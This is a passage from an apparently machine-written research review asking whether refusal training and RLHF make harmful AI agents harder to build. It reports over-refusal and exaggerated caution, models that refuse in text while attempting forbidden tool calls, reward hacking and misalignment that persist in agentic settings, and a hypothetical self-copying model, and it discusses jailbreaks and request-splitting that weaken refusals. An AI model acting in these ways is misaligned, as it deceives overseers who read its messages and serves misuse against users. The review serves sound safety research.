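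The benefit of tuning also depends on the builder's skill. A builder who knows how to write an answer-key prompt can get GPT-4's exam performance out of the base model, but a plain question may not be enough. If tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach, it helps unskilled builders most, including malicious ones.

### Gains measured in training compute

It is hard to compare a win rate with an exam score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model that took an amount of computing C to train reaches some score after an improvement such as tuning. Let C′ be the computing that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The gain is

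$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the improvement is worth as much, on that test, as five times the training.

This comparison uses published results rather than new experiments. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training computing is proportional to the number of parameters. For InstructGPT, supervised tuning improved the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in size did, and adding RLHF improved them more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplied together, these are equivalent to increasing training computing more than 3,900-fold. On three public benchmarks, one for truthful answers and two for summaries, the small tuned model beat the full GPT-3, which is equivalent to a gain of more than 130-fold. Many other benchmarks showed no gain.

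The figure of 3,900 doesn't mean the builder gets something like a model 3,900 times larger. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic, since the raters' preference is exactly what RLHF trains for. They also point out that a high number may only show that more computing helps little on a given test. If each tenfold increase in computing adds one point to a score, a four-point improvement counts as a gain of 10,000, even if those four points matter little.

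The evidence on compute is more solid. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion operations a second for a day). Supervised tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated only 0.3%, probably in part because they didn't count the ordinary text that OpenAI mixed in. On either figure, a developer with a base model could make it far easier to use with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Getting the same result by making GPT-3 larger would have taken much more. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes capable systems easier to build, even though the exams show little sign of new ability.

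### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In 2022, Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on some of its existing behaviors. They called the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined. They noticed that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and that best-of-N sampling gives a similar curve. They suggested that training that follows this pattern might only be refocusing the model.

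The question became more pressing when developers began to train models on automatically checked answers, which produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues tested it with a measure called pass@k. The model gets k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

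In a hypothetical example, the base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Training on checked answers raises the rate to 60% for problem A and lowers it to zero for problem B.

| Average over the two problems | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 92% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

Judged on a single attempt, the trained model looks 15 times better than the base model, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model would almost certainly have solved within 128 attempts.

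Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in practice. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up on every benchmark and then overtook them. On one set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

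A natural suspicion is that the base models were getting lucky, since a bad argument can end in the right number. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark of school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 questions on which it was right less than 5% of the time, and 24 of those had at least one sound solution. For the trained model the figures were 25 and 23. Luck also can't explain the programming results, which showed the same trend, because it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. (The programming experiments started from models that already had some tuning, so they are comparisons between two stages of tuning rather than with a base model.)

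Later work disputes how general this finding is. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which it interprets as an expansion of what the model can do. But 32 attempts is near the low end of the range in which Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up, so the two results may not conflict. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes their conclusion for curriculum training, in which the developer controls which problems the model practises on and when. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods then in use, and thought that much longer training, or practice over many steps with tools, might change the result. Developers have since moved toward both, so the 2025 result, on models of at most 32 billion parameters, is weak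 evidence about the largest models of 2026.

For someone building an agent, making an existing ability more reliable can matter almost as much as adding a new one. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent fails if any step fails. At 80% reliability per step, it finishes about 1% of the time, and at 98% it finishes about 67% of the time. Only the second agent is useful, though it has no new abilities. A good scaffold can make up for some of the first agent's unreliability by checking each step and retrying. Three attempts at 80% give 99.2% per step, and about 85% for the whole task. This works for code with tests, but not for sending an email, because it can't be undone.

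If Yue and colleagues are right, and if dangerous skills behave like mathematics (which they didn't test), then a base model can already do most of what its tuned version can. A company that publishes the base model but not the tuned one would be withholding convenience and reliability more than ability. A builder with a good way to check answers could sample the base model repeatedly and recover much of what the company withheld.

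### Calling tools

Agents need to call tools, a skill that ordinary exams don't test. A model has to choose the right function and write the call in exactly the format that the scaffold expects. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes small base models' scores on a benchmark of such calls, before and after AI agents tuned them. The table shows Qwen3-4B, a base model with about 4 billion parameters, and the version that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, made from it.

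| Benchmark | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| Difficult science questions (multiple choice) | 4.9% | 30.5% |
| School mathematics | 21.1% | 75.0% |
| Writing short Python functions | 6.1% | 56.1% |
| Open-ended chat | 0.4% | 13.6% |

The science questions have four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%. The base model scored 4.9%, so it mostly failed to give a usable answer. Most of its improvement therefore comes from learning to answer in the required form, and only the last few points could reflect knowledge or better reasoning. The jump in function calling probably has a similar explanation. A second base model, SmolLM3-3B, went from 6% to 86.5% on function calling after Codex with GPT-5.5 tuned it, and to 100% with a different tuning agent.

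That other agent also produced a version of Qwen3-4B that made 97% of its function calls correctly but scored 0.1% on open-ended chat, below the base model's 0.4%. A builder can therefore have a model that calls tools very well but is very poor at chat. The skills an agent needs don't by themselves produce the pleasant manner that raters reward, or vice versa.

The jump may overstate how much tuning improves the model. A base model might do much better with worked examples in its prompt, as GPT-4's base model did on the exams, and tuning aimed at a particular benchmark can teach its format without much else. A benchmark of function calls also doesn't show whether a model can work as an agent, for example by recovering from an error 30 steps into a task. But a scaffold can't use a call it can't read, so tuning removes an obstacle that every agent builder faces, whatever the agent is for.

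### What tuning costs

Some definitions of the alignment tax don't allow it to be negative. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning models for safety, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, and sets it to zero if performance stays the same or improves. That is reasonable for a paper about avoiding losses, but it would hide cases in which the safer model also reasons better. Allowing negative values is more informative, as is calculating the tax separately for instruction-following and for refusals.

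The original "alignment tax" had little to do with refusals. InstructGPT had almost no refusal training, yet it did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing text prediction back into the training. The tuned model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it in translation and on two reading tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues that found similar losses from RLHF in translation, reading comprehension and question-answering. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, reduced the losses most effectively, though a small loss remained.

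Size matters too. Bai and colleagues tuned models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over seven language benchmarks. Without worked examples in the prompt, tuning made the small models considerably worse and the two largest ones, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, better. With worked examples, the large models scored about the same before and after. (The human judgements came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small ones at a disadvantage.)

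Their programming results show the same pattern. RLHF improved the 52-billion-parameter model at writing Python functions, although the feedback contained hardly any code, but the untuned code model did slightly better still when its prompt began with a couple of code examples. A good prompt could therefore supply whatever RLHF had added, even though the improvement held for every number of attempts up to 100, which looks like new ability under pass@k.

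Tuning large models to follow instructions makes them better at what most builders want, which is doing as they are asked without elaborate prompting. It has little or no effect on knowledge and reasoning when the prompt is good, and makes the models slightly worse at a few skills such as translation. Developers have a commercial reason to do this tuning whether or not they care about safety, as the success of ChatGPT later confirmed.

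The effect of refusal training is harder to isolate. Bai and colleagues' benchmark scores are for models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, so they show only that any loss from refusal training in the large models was smaller than the gain from the rest of the training. Refusal training did cause problems in conversation, where many of the team's early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, so training had made the models too cautious and not helpful enough. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

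Larger models also seem to handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training their reward models, accuracy at picking the more helpful response fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Reward models only score responses, so this is indirect evidence about the assistants trained with them.

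Newer work measures how much safety training reduces the accuracy of models that reason at length before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) starts with training for reasoning, which weakened the models' existing safety behaviour, and then adds safety training to restore it. The safety training worked, but reasoning accuracy fell on three benchmarks. Of the two safety datasets compared, DirectRefusal made the model safer than SafeChain did, but also reduced its accuracy more. The researchers suspected that accuracy would fall less if the safety examples were closer to a model's own way of writing. One model did fit its SafeChain examples unusually closely, but its harmfulness also fell by less than in the other models, so they concluded that the trade-off remained.

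Testing the constraint claim requires comparing a capable model with and without refusal training. *Safety Tax* made this comparison and found that the training reduced the model's reasoning ability. It is less clear that learning to refuse caused the loss. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that supervised training that didn't teach refusal still lowered a model's scores by 4 to 8 points on average across six benchmarks outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. The experiments in *Safety Tax* also trained on fixed sets of examples, so part of the loss could come from that method. A fair control would give the same model an equal amount of training on harmless examples and measure how much reasoning ability it lost.

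The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but this evidence doesn't show that the loss is inevitable. Researchers are already trying to reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists methods such as using safety data with shorter reasoning, which seems to give a better trade-off, and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR²* replaces part of the supervised training with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check. If methods like these succeed, training models to refuse could cause almost no loss.

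The loss in *Safety Tax* was in general reasoning, which a benign agent needs as much as a harmful one. A positive tax of this kind leaves a malicious builder with a weaker model, but it doesn't make a harmful agent any harder to build than a benign one. It also gives well-intentioned builders a reason to want a version without the refusals. Ouyang and colleagues worried in 2022 that if safety training made a model worse at tasks people care about, some of them would choose a less aligned but more capable model.

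## Experiments that give chat-trained models tools

Refusal training rewards a model for the text it writes to a user. In an agent, the scaffold also finds tool calls in the model's output and runs them, and a call can move money or export a patient's records regardless of the text that comes with it. If refusals learned in conversation don't extend to tool calls, a customer of a hosted model can bypass them just by building an agent. The claim that RLHF makes unaligned systems harder to build would then fail for these customers, the builders it should fit best.

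### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put matching requests to five open-weight models in three settings. In plain chat, the model had no tools. In the ordinary tool setting, the model had five tools and the request asked it to use them. The stress setting added pressure in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and half were harmful, such as a request for a patient's full record without going through the access procedure. The researchers also varied the phrasing and the system prompt (the standing instructions a builder places before the conversation), which gave 2,304 prompts in all. These included 384 harmful requests that every model received in all three settings.

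For each of the 20 tools, the researchers wrote code that checks a call for one forbidden action, such as leaving a required authorisation blank or turning on the option to include protected health data. The checks flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of tool runs on benign requests, so false alarms were rare. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each chat reply was a refusal.

A simple count of unsafe calls wouldn't show whether refusals carry over, because a model that seldom refuses in chat has few refusals to lose. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat, and called the result conditioned divergence:

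$$\text{divergence}=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests (75%) in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. It also made unsafe calls on 59 of the 95 requests it hadn't refused in chat. Divergence excludes those 95 requests, but the last column of the table covers them. Gupta and colleagues don't report that column, but it can be calculated from their other figures.

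| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Refusals still carried over in part, since all five models were less likely to make an unsafe call on a request they had refused in chat than on one they hadn't. The risk was about half as large for Llama but only a sixth smaller for Qwen.

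Most of the failures happened without a jailbreak. The stress setting raised divergence from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral, but didn't raise it for the other three models.

Safety reminders in the system prompt helped more. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. A well-meaning builder can add a reminder with almost no effort, but a malicious builder, who also writes the system prompt, can leave it out.

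When the models did call a tool in response to a harmful request, 73% to 100% of those calls were unsafe. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examines what follows such calls in seven open models. On average, 74.5% of these calls ended in harmful output, or 59.5% by a stricter standard. Models that don't refuse before calling a tool seem unlikely to refuse afterward.

Gupta and colleagues' analysis of the models' internals fits this. They measured a signal in each model that is associated with refusing in chat. The signal was weaker in the tool setting for four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring it to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four models, and did so mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. They concluded that the signal mainly affects whether a model acts and has little effect on how safely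 it acts, so it explains only part of the failure.

### What the matched requests leave open

The tool versions of the requests name the tools, while the chat versions never mention them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording, as the researchers acknowledge. A model without tools also can't fetch a student's records, so when Llama answered such a request in chat with "I can't fulfill that request", it may have been stating a fact about its abilities. Counting any such answers as refusals would make the divergence look larger than it is.

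The scaffold was also minimal. It gave the model some tools and collected its reply, without memory, planning or any execution of the tool calls. In one case a user asked Gemma to "quietly" pull a patient's record without an access request. Gemma refused and asked for the patient's number, but in the same turn it called the tool with a made-up number and the option to include protected health data switched on. The check rightly counts this as an attempt. In a real hospital, though, the call would probably have returned the wrong patient's record or nothing, so it wouldn't have helped the user much.

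The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are small by current standards. Llama's results also warrant some caution because its overall rate of unsafe calls is 29% in the main results but 45% to 61% in the smaller samples used for the internal analysis.

The experiment has no helpful-only model to compare with, which matters most for the constraint claim. It shows that refusal training doesn't stop every unsafe call when a model gets tools, but not how many such calls the same model would have made without that training. The benign requests provide a rough substitute for the missing comparison. In one set of runs, Command R called a tool on 12% of harmful requests and 42% of benign ones, and Gemma on 15% and 39%. Both were clearly less likely to call a tool when a request was harmful. Qwen's rate hardly changed, at 61% for harmful requests and 66% for benign ones.

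### Refusing and acting in the same run

Gupta and colleagues built on *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which tested six larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, in six regulated areas. Most of its harmful scenarios used a jailbreak, and each ran under three kinds of system prompt: one neutral, one safety-minded and one that encouraged tool use. Removing errors left 17,420 runs.

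Cartagena and Teixeira gave their models tools in every run and compared the calls a model made with its final message in the same run. Gupta and colleagues wrongly describe the study as posing each request once in chat and once with tools. The results show whether a written refusal means that the model did nothing, but not whether a request refused in ordinary chat would succeed with tools.

Models often refused in their final message but had also attempted a forbidden call. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude the share was 7%. With the safety-minded prompt, the shares ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. Anyone monitoring agents by reading their messages would miss many forbidden actions.

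Some of these runs are less alarming than they sound. The model writes its final message after the tool calls, so it may fetch data, see that it is sensitive and decline to pass it on. The measure also excludes runs in which the planted personal data appeared in the message. If a hospital runs the scaffold and a member of staff asks for something improper, a refusal after the call keeps the data from that person. It does not keep the data from a malicious builder, whose own program ran the tool and already has the result.

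Judged only by its actions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of harmful runs with the neutral prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Much of this difference came from Claude using tools less. It made no calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude did better mostly by avoiding tools rather than by judging requests better.

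That conclusion may be too harsh. In four of the six areas, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, so making no call was the right response to a harmful request. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 legitimate runs, but a model that did nothing would get the same result, so this doesn't show whether Claude also avoided calling tools when the request was legitimate.

In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the prompt was a jailbreak and that it would not help bypass security. It then tried to read four live passwords and keys, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The attempts failed because this run included software that blocks forbidden calls. Across the study, blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls, so the reduction can't be attributed to tuning.

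Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that models write text and choose tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. Their own results count against a strong version of this hypothesis. The safety-focused prompt raised the share of runs without forbidden tool calls in every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points, so written safety instructions can evidently influence actions.

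### Openly malicious tasks

Many of the requests in these two studies resemble office tasks that involve breaking a rule. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives agents explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Its two main scores are a harm score and a refusal rate. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge model scores each run from 0 to 1 for how much of the task the agent completed, and also checks every message for a refusal. A run counts as refused even if the refusal comes after several tool calls, so the refusal rate alone can make an agent look safer than it was.

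The table shows how often several Grok models from the company xAI complied with AgentHarm's harmful requests when no jailbreak was used. The figures come from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Where a model has two figures, one is for its reasoning mode and the other for its non-reasoning mode.

| Model | Chat, reasoning / non-reasoning | AgentHarm, reasoning / non-reasoning |
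|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% / 0% | 8% / 10% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7% / 5% | 14% / 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 30% |

The 30% for Grok 4.20 is the newest of these results, since xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has no section on AgentHarm. The large gap between Grok 4.20's two columns may overstate how much its chat training fails to carry over to tool use, because the columns come from different sets of requests. The chat test uses several thousand of xAI's own prompts, and AgentHarm may be harder.

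The gap between chat and agentic behavior looks much smaller in a different test by xAI. An automated auditor built chat and agentic scenarios to test whether the model would cooperate with misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 14% of the chat scenarios and 18% of the agentic ones. Grok 4.1 cooperated in 33% and 24%, and Grok 4 in 19% and 16%, so both cooperated less often as agents.

Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of scenarios when the system prompt encouraged misuse, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model's better instruction-following, which is the effect the capability claim predicts. But Grok 4.20 did not comply with about 70% of AgentHarm's openly malicious tasks, so it would be a real obstacle to a customer who doesn't disguise the request.

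Adding research tools can considerably weaken a model's refusals. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, reports that DeepSeek-R1 rejected 53.7% of them on its own and 12.1% inside an agent called WebThinker. But *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that a scaffold made GPT-5.2 harder to jailbreak.

### A model that RLHF repaired only in chat

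In all of these experiments, somebody asks for something harmful. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers. Its report (Anthropic 2026) calls obeying such requests harmful compliance, and distinguishes this from agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues motivations of its own. Agentic misalignment is the greater worry for a well-meaning builder.

One possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied its consequences in a 2025 paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Emergent misalignment happens when a narrow bad habit learned in training spreads into many other kinds of bad behaviour.

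MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair a misaligned model with standard RLHF. The model then behaved well in chat evaluations but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, according to *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026). A developer that trained and tested the model only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

This outcome is unsurprising because, if the training prompts are all conversations, a model that behaves well only in conversation earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. The objective doesn't favour either, so which one the developer gets depends on how the model generalises.

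Changing the earlier training was one remedy that worked. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting, in which the system prompt presents reward hacking as acceptable during training. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment didn't follow. A plausible reason is that hacking with permission doesn't break any rule, so the training doesn't teach the model to break rules in general.

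*Shallow Beliefs* also tested the remedy itself and found that it worked, but an alternative failed. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents to give them a favourable view of reward hacking, and the models described it positively across many tests. After learning to hack, however, they became more misaligned than models that had received no treatment.

After inoculation prompting, the builder still has a model that cheats. The method's apparent success may also depend on which contexts people test, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. The RLHF that repaired the model's behavior only in chat would be one example, with the agentic setting as the trigger.

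These experiments deliberately start from models that training has made misaligned, so they can't show how many commercial models have the same problem. But they show that a model's good behaviour in chat after RLHF is weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent.

### The assumption behind chat tests and chat training

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young turn this into a general argument. Many safety tests describe a situation to a model in a few sentences and ask what it would do. Using the answers to judge how safe an agent will be requires an assumption that they call scaffold-generalisation: the model's responses to descriptions must carry over to its behaviour in real situations inside a scaffold. (It also requires the behaviour to hold across different situations, but they concentrate on scaffolds because they think researchers have neglected them.)

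They give four differences between a model answering questions and an agent built on it.

- **Inputs.** A test describes the situation briefly and usually points out what matters morally. An agent has to work this out from a large amount of mixed material.
- **Outputs.** A test often offers a few fixed answers. An agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A test usually ends after one response, whereas an agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts over many steps.
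- **Internal processing.** A scaffold adds memory and prompts the model to plan, which changes how it reaches a decision.

Their example of the difference in inputs is an AI system that a company is about to replace. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then has to say whether it would. In the agent version, it receives no question, only a chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email that mentions an upgrade, and a folder of deployment files. The agent would have to notice that the email concerns its own replacement and that the files give it a way to act, so the model's answer to the questionnaire may reveal little about what it would do as an agent.

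They cite a scaffold that raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, which shows that a scaffold can make a model more capable, but not that it makes the model more willing to do harm. Studies in which agents carry out requests that their models refuse in chat are more relevant, but these studies can have other problems. Kumar and colleagues, for example, found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours that the model refused in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira note that people had rewritten the prompts for that result, so the browser wasn't the only difference.

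A chat test could be useful even if models behave differently as agents, as long as models that do better in chat also tend to do better as agents. Gupta and colleagues' five models don't show that pattern clearly, though five is too few to settle it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and say that whether chat results carry over to agents is an open empirical question. They propose checking whether safety tests detect agents that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

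They then apply the same argument to alignment training. A developer that relies on standard RLHF, which trains on single prompts and responses, to make agents safe also assumes that behaviour carries over from chat to scaffold. Developers have reported signs that it carries over imperfectly. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that some misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only interactions than when the model operated a graphical interface. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces.

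### Training on actions

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest extending safety training to agentic tasks by applying RLHF to sequences of tool calls, with people rating what the agent does. Their code for detecting forbidden calls could also supply the reward automatically. That would avoid the cost of expert raters, but only for rules that a program can check one call at a time, so it would miss a harmful plan made of permitted steps.

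Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young favour such training but doubt it will be enough. Customers can put a hosted model into scaffolds its developer has never seen, and good behaviour learned in one scaffold may not extend to others. Realistic tasks also need more computing power than single responses, and raters find it harder to judge a long series of actions.

Some developers already do a version of this. While training Grok 4.20, xAI used a model to judge harmful behaviour and lowered the reward for it, in some cases within environments built to provoke it. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 22% for Grok 4.1, and against xAI in 4%, compared with 12%. Over the same period, compliance with harmful requests on AgentHarm rose. The two models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of this training, but they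 show that reducing one kind of agentic harm doesn't guarantee reducing another.

Another approach trains a model to recall and reason about written safety rules before it answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that this makes models more resistant to jailbreaks and substantially reduces covert behaviour. They use this evidence to show that internal processing matters, but it also suggests that training can improve a model's behaviour, not only the wording of its replies. Builders can get some of the same benefit without training by using a scaffold that makes the model check for harm and gives it an explicit option to refuse, as in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026).

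The best evidence that restraint can extend to actions comes from newer models. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, on tasks where the harm becomes apparent only when the agent connects information from different screens. Claude Opus 5.5, at a low reasoning setting, took the harmful action in 0.0% of runs and left only 0.4% unfinished, so it wasn't avoiding harm by getting stuck. GPT-6.1 Sol, at a low setting, took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs and didn't finish another 26%. At a high setting, it took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but *SEAM* doesn't count this as extra safety because the agent ran out of steps in 94.7% of runs.

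Other models did far worse on the 102 medical and medication tasks. Ten configurations took the harmful action between 20% and 95% of the time, with an average of 54%. An agent can therefore have a near-zero rate of harmful actions on this kind of task, but capability and chat training don't guarantee it. The results also don't show which part of Opus 5.5's training was responsible for its low rate, or whether the rate would stay low if a builder deliberately kept the incriminating screen out of view.

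## Experiments that change the scaffold, the weights or the later training

Builders rarely use a model as its developer tested it. They put it in their own scaffold, and with an open-weight model they can also alter the parameters or train it further for a particular job. Any of these changes might weaken the restraint that tuning gave the model, whether or not the builder wants that. The restraint would be of little use if ordinary engineering removed it, but it could still make unaligned systems harder to build if removing it took deliberate effort, depending on how much.

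### Six models in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same safety tests with and without a scaffold and collected 60,112 scored responses. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search the data for a convenient result afterwards.

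The ReAct scaffold lets a model alternate between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into parts. Separate calls answer the parts without seeing the whole question, and a last call combines their answers.

The share of responses counted as safe was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 percentage points as equivalent, and both confidence intervals fit inside that margin, so the result is evidence that the average effect is small rather than just a failure to detect one. The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks, though, because the only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question,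 and the models used one in only about a quarter of the runs. In the rest, the scaffold did little more than add instructions to the prompt.

Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points. (Gringras had used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software, but the drop was still 5.6 points with Opus left out.)

Much of that drop seems to come from the format of the tests. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and when models split up a question, they usually left out the answer options. Suppose a question mentions a man and a woman who work at a hospital, asks which of them is the surgeon, and offers "the man", "the woman" and "not enough information". A call given only "Which of them is the surgeon?" is more likely to guess. The last call gets the options, but it may rely on that guess.

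Gringras checked this by restoring the options in every call, on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe.

| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

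Restoring the options reversed 91% of the drop for Opus and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The missing options therefore explain much of the drop in most of the models, but not all of it.

The format matters even without a scaffold. On matched questions, 33.7% of multiple-choice answers did not flatter the user, compared with 53.3% of open-ended ones. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the others. Still, when two versions of the same test differ by about 20 points, a change of a few points after adding a scaffold is hard to interpret.

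The averages also hide large differences between models. With map-reduce, the average share of answers that resisted flattery hardly changed across the five models with usable data, but it fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

### What those tests leave out

The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). None includes a harmful task for an agent. The small effects of ReAct and the critic are therefore no evidence that a model in a scaffold will still refuse harmful tasks, and the experiments on tool calls suggest that many refusals disappear.

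The over-refusal benchmark comes closest, because 125 of its 500 prompts are unsafe and a model should decline them. Llama 4 declined 94.4% of these without a scaffold and 83.2% with map-reduce, which means it complied with 14 more. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on the harmless prompts fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. The benchmark counts an answer to a harmless prompt as a safe response and has three harmless prompts for every unsafe one, so its overall score rose by 8.4 points with map-reduce even though Llama 4 had become easier to misuse.

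A plausible explanation for Llama 4's result is that part of a harmful request can look innocent. Splitting requests could cause a larger fall than the 11 points measured, because the last call in Gringras's scaffold still received the original request, and a malicious builder could withhold it.

The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording. An aggressive instruction to check for bias lowered all six models' accuracy on the bias questions, by between 2 and 22 points. The models had started to answer that a question couldn't be settled when the passage did settle it. An equally aggressive instruction to look for common misconceptions raised truthfulness scores in all six, by up to 19 points. The mildest bias instruction changed the bias scores by less than 4 points, but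 a moderate one lowered them by 7 to 10 points in GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Mistral.

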